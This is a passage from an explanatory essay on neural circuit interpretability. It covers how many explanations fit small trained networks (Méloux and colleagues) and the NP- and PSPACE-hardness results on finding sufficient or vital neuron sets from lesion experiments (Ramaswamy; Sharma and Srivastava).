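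He then considered which function a puzzle designer would have chosen. It had to be hard to run backwards, and the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. Both facts suggested a hash function, which scrambles a text into a number of fixed length. He calculated several common hashes of the same text and compared them with the activity near the end of the network, which matched the MD5 hash.

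As with the adder on the microprocessor, knowing what to look for succeeded where a complete wiring diagram had not. But this guess relied on the habits of human designers, and a trained network has no designer whose choices you could guess this way.

Once he had the hypothesis, Alex could match ranges of neurons to the variables of MD5. He also found a bug that Jane Street hadn't known about, which made the network give wrong hashes for texts longer than 32 characters. He traced it to the first seven layers, where a circuit stored the length of the text incorrectly.

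He still could not tell from this which text would make the network output 1, because a hash function is designed to prevent anyone from working backwards. The answer was a pair of English words, which he found by trying one pair after another. His first attempt had failed because his list contained only the 10,000 most common words.

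## How many explanations fit, and how hard they are to find

An explanation of a circuit may pass every test, but a different one might have passed too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the available data fit only one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of trained networks are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that only one passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough for a computer to check each candidate explanation.

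### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A complete explanation has to specify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons act as those gates. Researchers look for these in either order, and Méloux and colleagues tried both orders.

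The circuit-first search ran each subcircuit with all the other neurons and connections removed, and kept it if it still computed XOR perfectly. The network's 18 connections can be kept or removed in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, and 85 subcircuits passed.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for logic gates in each of the 85 subcircuits. A gate's output is 0 or 1, but a neuron's activity can take many values, so they had to choose a boundary between "0" and "1" for each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. With the boundary at 0.2 the neuron computes OR, and with the boundary at 0.7 it computes AND. They accepted any reading in which some gate could produce each neuron's 0s and 1s from those of the neurons feeding it. The subcircuits averaged 535.8 acceptable readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

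The algorithm-first search starts from a formula, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both", and looks for neurons that carry the intermediate results, here "at least one" and "not both". It tests each candidate with interchange interventions, the activity swaps used to train the InterpBench transformers, and checks whether the output matches what the formula gives after the same swap. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to try. Both formulas tested on this network passed perfectly, and together they fitted it in 159 different ways.

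As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates, because that search had to skip subcircuits that included most of the network. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subcircuits that each performed the same computation as those layers. Any working subcircuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no working subcircuit or at least 3,209.

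### How different the explanations are

These totals overstate the disagreement. For one subcircuit of another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. In some, a neuron computes the OR of two earlier neurons, and in others it copies the first of the two. But the first neuron is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Whenever the second is 1, the first is too, so OR and "copy the first" always give the same result. The same check on the whole list shows that the 24 readings contain only six ways of dividing the neurons' activity into 0s and 1s, each with four choices of gates that differ only for combinations the network never produces from its inputs.

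The algorithm-first results for that network contain similar duplicates. Four of 56 possible formulas fitted, but they amount to two methods. "At least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are the same computation with 0 and 1 exchanged in the intermediate results. The same freedom of labelling let one physical gate be read as both an AND and an OR. The other two formulas are also relabellings of each other, and differ from the first two only by adding an unnecessary second check that at least one input is 1.

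Some real ambiguity remains, because "at least one" could be assigned to either of two neurons in the first hidden layer, and both assignments passed all the interventions. The 85 subcircuits in the main example are also different sets of parts, but it is less clear whether they are rival explanations. They may be redundant, like the engines of an aircraft that can fly on either of its two. The mistake would then be to find one engine and call it *the* mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers in the field habitually write about "the circuit" for a task.

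### Stricter tests, or several explanations

One response is to accept the ambiguity. If each explanation lets a practical user predict and control the network's behaviour, that user may not care which is "true". Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

This practical attitude works as long as the explanations agree about every intervention the user might make. If one implies that disabling a certain neuron will break the network and another implies that it won't, someone who wants control has to find out whether it does, and disabling the neuron will rule out at least one of them. So the user still needs stricter tests, except where the remaining differences could never matter to anyone.

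Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that an extra node is reason enough to reject an entirely different account. They put more hope in causal tests that cover the whole network. Running a subcircuit alone shows that it *can* perform the task, but not that the intact network relies on it. A stricter test would also require evidence that the parts left out make no difference when the network runs normally. The causal abstraction error, which did best in the 2026 benchmark that included the 6502, has this requirement built in.

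Méloux and colleagues also trained networks of the same size to compute several gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. This is mildly encouraging for biology, since neurons in an animal usually serve more than one behaviour. It also fits the suggestion that neuromodulators would rule out many of the parameter settings that produce the crab's rhythm. But the networks that computed several gates still had many explanations for each one.

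### When there are too many lesions to try

Listing every explanation soon becomes impossible. With five neurons in each hidden layer, the XOR network has 40 connections, and there are about 1.1 trillion ways to keep or remove them. The number of possible lesion experiments grows just as fast. Testing every combination of lesions in a circuit of 30 neurons, about as many as in the crab's ganglion, would take 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) experiments, or 34 years at one per second. The worm's 302 neurons would require about 8 × 10⁹⁰ experiments, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

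A search can be easy even when the number of possibilities is huge. A map of 302 towns may contain an astronomical number of routes between two of them. A standard algorithm still finds the shortest in roughly 302², or 91,000, steps, without checking most of them. The question is whether lesion experiments have a similar shortcut.

An experimenter who sees only whether a behaviour occurs may need a huge number of tests to find what triggers it. Suppose 30 neurons trigger a movement whenever at least 16 of them are active, or when one particular group of 15 is. Tests with 16 or more active neurons always succeed, and tests with fewer than 15 always fail, so neither kind of test helps identify the special group. The experimenter can only try groups of 15, and there are 155,117,520 of them. Someone with the wiring diagram and the thresholds would find the answer at once, because one cell would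 receive input from just those 15 neurons and fire only when all of them did. Other circuits stay hard to decode even when the wiring is known.

### Circuits that stay hard with the wiring known

In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) proved that such circuits exist if a widely believed conjecture is true. He considers one animal in one fixed state, and one behaviour that either occurs or doesn't. The experimenter has the wiring diagram, can record every neuron, and can stimulate or silence any set of them.

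A set of neurons is sufficient if the behaviour still occurs when all the others are silenced. (Ramaswamy calls this a degenerate circuit.) A vital set has at least one member in common with every sufficient set, so silencing it always stops the behaviour. A set of either kind is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do. Ramaswamy calls an understanding of the circuit comprehensive only if it lets someone quickly answer questions like these:

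| Question | Problem used to prove it hard |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient set of exactly k neurons, and which? | Clique |
| Is there a minimal sufficient set of k neurons, and which? | Clique |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Clique |
| Which neurons belong to every sufficient set? | Clique |
| How many minimal vital sets of k neurons are there? | Clique |
| Is there a minimal vital set of k neurons, and which? | Hitting set |

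Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which the evidence for a "yes" can be checked that quickly. For example, to check that a given set of k neurons is sufficient, you silence all the others once and observe the result. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

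Ramaswamy proves that, unless P = NP, no method can always answer any of the six questions in polynomial time. He does this by turning a problem known to be NP-hard into a neural circuit, so that answering the question about the circuit also solves the original problem.

The clique problem is to decide whether a group of n people contains k who all know one another. Ramaswamy represents each person with a neuron and connects two neurons in both directions if the two people know each other. A sensory neuron makes all these neurons fire at once. After that, a neuron fires a second time only if at least k − 1 of its neighbours have just fired. A motor neuron produces the behaviour if all n neurons fire together, or if it receives two consecutive volleys of k spikes each.

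If we silence all but k of the n neurons, the first volley has k spikes. The second also has k only if each of these neurons has k − 1 active neighbours, which means that all k people know one another. The circuit therefore has a sufficient set of k + 2 neurons, counting the sensory and motor neurons, exactly when the group contains k mutual acquaintances. Large blocks of neurons that all connect to one another are unrealistic, but Ramaswamy shows how to avoid them by replacing each connection with a small relay circuit.

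The hitting set problem starts from several lists and asks whether some set of k items includes at least one item from every list. In Ramaswamy's circuit, the first layer has one neuron for each item. Each second-layer neuron stands for a list and fires only if all the items on that list fire, and the motor neuron fires if any second-layer neuron does. For example, four neurons a, b, c and d might form the lists {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. Silencing b and c stops all the second-layer neurons from firing, while silencing any one of the four leaves at least one list working. Ramaswamy includes k + 1 copies of each second-layer neuron so that an experimenter who silences k neurons can't disable a list by silencing all its copies. The answer is obvious with four neurons, but no known method is always fast with hundreds of neurons and overlapping lists.

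Finding the neurons that belong to every sufficient set would be much easier if silencing more neurons never restored a lost behaviour. You could then silence the neurons one at a time, which would take 302 experiments for 302 neurons. Ramaswamy's circuit for this question breaks that rule. Silencing one of its interneurons normally stops the behaviour, but also silencing the neurons for everyone outside a group of k acquaintances restores it, much as a second lesion can undo the effect of the first in the Sprague effect. An earlier paper, *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits* (Ramaswamy, 2018), overlooks this when it describes the vital neurons as exactly the ones whose silencing stops the behaviour.

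### What the theorem limits

Ramaswamy states the result more strongly, saying that exponentially many experiments are needed, but P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial methods. A method could take n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For 302 neurons, that is about 3 × 10²⁰ steps instead of 8 × 10⁹⁰. Ruling out such methods requires a stronger conjecture about NP-hard problems. The distinction hardly matters at one experiment per second, since even the smaller number would take trillions of years.

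More importantly, the theorem limits experiments and calculation taken together. The proof converts a plan of experiments into a computer program by simulating each experiment, and the program is fast only if deciding what to do next is also fast. An experimenter who had measured the rule of every neuron could stop experimenting and work out the rest on a computer, but the calculation might take exponentially long. Ramaswamy points out that this obstacle would remain even with an exact simulation of the whole brain.

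Ramaswamy also compared the number of neurons in nine animals, from the worm to the elephant, with their lifespans in seconds. Most have more neurons than seconds to live, so an experimenter doing one experiment per second couldn't silence each neuron in one animal even once. He insists on a single animal because individuals differ, but the worm researchers plan to pool results from tens of thousands of worms a year, which is reasonable for studying whatever the worms have in common.

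For large brains, Ramaswamy proposes a more modest goal that needs very few experiments: finding a point at which silencing one more neuron stops the behaviour. If an experimenter silenced the neurons one after another, in any order, the behaviour would occur at the start, with every neuron active, and not at the end, with every neuron silent, so such a point must exist. To find one, the experimenter silences the first half of the list. If the behaviour survives, the second half contains such a point, and if it doesn't, the first half does. Each experiment halves the range left to search, so 302 neurons need about 9 experiments and 100 billion need about 37.

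The result is a sufficient set with at least one neuron whose removal alone would make it insufficient, but most of the other neurons may be irrelevant. Suppose the behaviour depends only on neurons 5 and 200 of the worm's 302, and the experimenter silences them in numerical order. The search stops at neuron 5 and returns neurons 5 to 302, a set of 298 neurons of which 296 are irrelevant.

In a circuit where further lesions never restore the behaviour, the experimenter can use far fewer experiments by repeating the search. A second search, with neuron 5 kept active throughout, finds neuron 200, and another experiment confirms that the two are sufficient together. This takes about 20 experiments. The method finds a minimal sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest one. Much of the practical difficulty therefore depends on how often lesions cancel each other out in real circuits.

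### When nobody can tell whether a neuron will ever fire

Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, showed that loops make the problem even harder. They studied circuits of threshold units in which every signal takes one step to travel and only the input neuron is active at the start. They asked whether the output neuron would ever fire.

They proved that this question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. The result holds even if no neuron has more than six connections and no weight or threshold is larger than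 2 in absolute value.

Modest memory is enough because the computer only has to store the circuit's present state and count the steps. A circuit of N neurons has 2ᴺ possible states. If the output neuron hasn't fired after that many steps, the circuit must have repeated a state, and it will keep repeating the same sequence forever.

To prove hardness, Sharma and Srivastava start from a logical game in which two players take turns setting on-off variables, and the first player wins if a given formula comes out true. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. They build a counter out of neurons that runs through all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables, while other neurons check the formula for each setting. For each variable the second player sets, some neurons store whether the first player can force a win when it is 0. When the counter reaches the settings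 where it is 1, these neurons pass on a signal only if the first player can force a win in both cases. The output neuron eventually fires if and only if the first player can force a win in the whole game.

With 30 variables, the counter takes more than a billion steps to run through all the settings, and the output neuron may stay silent for most of that time before it fires. This would be impossible without loops, because a signal would pass through the circuit once and a computer could simulate it quickly.

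Sharma and Srivastava deduce that the first four questions in Ramaswamy's table are also PSPACE-hard. Their argument uses a circuit that might never produce the behaviour, which here is the firing of the output neuron. If it never does, the input and output neurons alone are sufficient, because Sharma and Srivastava count a smaller circuit that also never produces the behaviour as equivalent. If it does, a sufficient set needs at least one more neuron. Someone who could find the smallest sufficient set could therefore tell whether the output neuron ever fires.

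Predicting the effect of a single lesion can be PSPACE-hard, even when neuroscientists already know the behaviour occurs from watching the animal. The published argument doesn't cover this case, but a small change to the circuit extends it. Adding one neuron that carries a signal straight from the input to the output makes the behaviour always occur within two steps. Predicting whether it still occurs when that neuron is silenced means solving the original problem.

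A stronger objection to the PSPACE results is that they depend on circuits that may take exponentially long to respond, while animals have to act quickly. If a behaviour has to begin within a second and the circuit works in steps of a millisecond, a computer needs to simulate only 1,000 steps, which is easy. Ramaswamy's NP-hardness results seem more relevant to brains because his circuits respond within a few steps.

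Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier. Sharma and Srivastava prove that, for any fixed whole number c, it is PSPACE-hard to find a sufficient set at most c·log N times as large as the smallest. Such a set would settle the original question of whether the behaviour occurs. If the set is large, the smallest set must have more than two neurons, so the behaviour occurs. If it is small, a computer can simulate it completely to find out. With N = 1,000 and c = 1, the dividing line is 20 neurons, which have only about a million states. This proof also relies on very slow circuits, so it leaves open whether approximation is hard for circuits that must respond quickly.

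For circuits like the one built from lists, a good approximation is to repeatedly silence the neuron that appears on the most lists still working. With m lists, this greedy method never silences more than about 1 + ln m times the smallest possible number of neurons. For 1,000 lists the factor is about 8, and it is often much smaller in practice. But the experimenter has to know the lists to use this method.

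### Circuit discovery in artificial networks

Ramaswamy speculated that deep networks might present a similar obstacle. The circuit built from lists is already a small artificial network, because it has no loops and needs only AND and OR, which ReLU neurons can compute when their inputs are 0 or 1. Finding the smallest set of hidden units whose ablation removes an output is NP-hard for artificial networks too, even when every weight is known.

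Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied such questions systematically in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They analysed multilayer perceptrons, which, like the XOR networks, consist only of successive layers of neurons. They found that many goals of circuit discovery are intractable in the worst case, including finding a small subcircuit that reproduces the network's output. Several problems stay intractable even when particular features of the network or the subcircuit are small, and some have no efficient approximation either. These results assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

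More modest questions are tractable. Ramaswamy's halving search can find a subcircuit that reproduces the output for a given input and contains at least one unit whose removal would stop it from doing so. A computer can also quickly find any neurons that respond to every input on one list and to none on another, because it only has to run the network once for each input. As with tuning curves, though, the network may not use the information these neurons carry.

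Even when an explanation is hard to find, checking it can take little computing time, as it did for most systems in the 2026 benchmark. This is one reason to let people or language models guess at explanations and use the computing time to test them.

### Whether real circuits are hard

These theorems all concern the worst case. They show that some circuits are too hard for any fast method, but not that the crab's ganglion or a trained transformer is one of them. Ramaswamy worries that his hard circuits look simple, and expects circuits with more complicated tasks to be at least as hard to understand. This doesn't follow, because evolution or training might rarely produce circuits like his. Their layout is simple, but each one's connections encode an arbitrary network of acquaintances, and its motor neuron is tuned to respond to exactly k spikes.

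Modules would shorten the search. If 30 neurons form six independent groups of five, and the experimenter knows the groups and can test each one separately, the search takes 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experiments instead of the 1.07 billion. But the modules themselves may be large and hard to search. Ramaswamy's circuit for counting vital sets consists of k separate modules, each containing a clique problem, and the count remains intractable.

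These questions are also a flawed test of understanding. You now know what every neuron in Ramaswamy's clique circuit does and why it is there, but you probably couldn't find the smallest sufficient set in a version with 300 neurons. Similarly, Alex understood the Jane Street network completely before he knew which text would make it output 1. It seems odd to say that nobody understands a circuit just because it implements a hard problem.

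Answering all six questions would not amount to decoding the circuit either. If the behaviour to be explained is that the four-unit adder gets every sum right, then all four units are vital and the only sufficient set is the whole circuit. Those two facts answer every question in the table without describing how the circuit carries.

The difficulty also depends heavily on k. The questions are hard when the sets can be of any size, but an experimenter can test every small set. In the worm there are 302 single lesions, 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. At one per second, these would take about five minutes, 13 hours and 53 days respectively. An exhaustive search could therefore find two or three neurons that stop a behaviour when silenced together, provided that the worms are similar enough to combine results from different animals.
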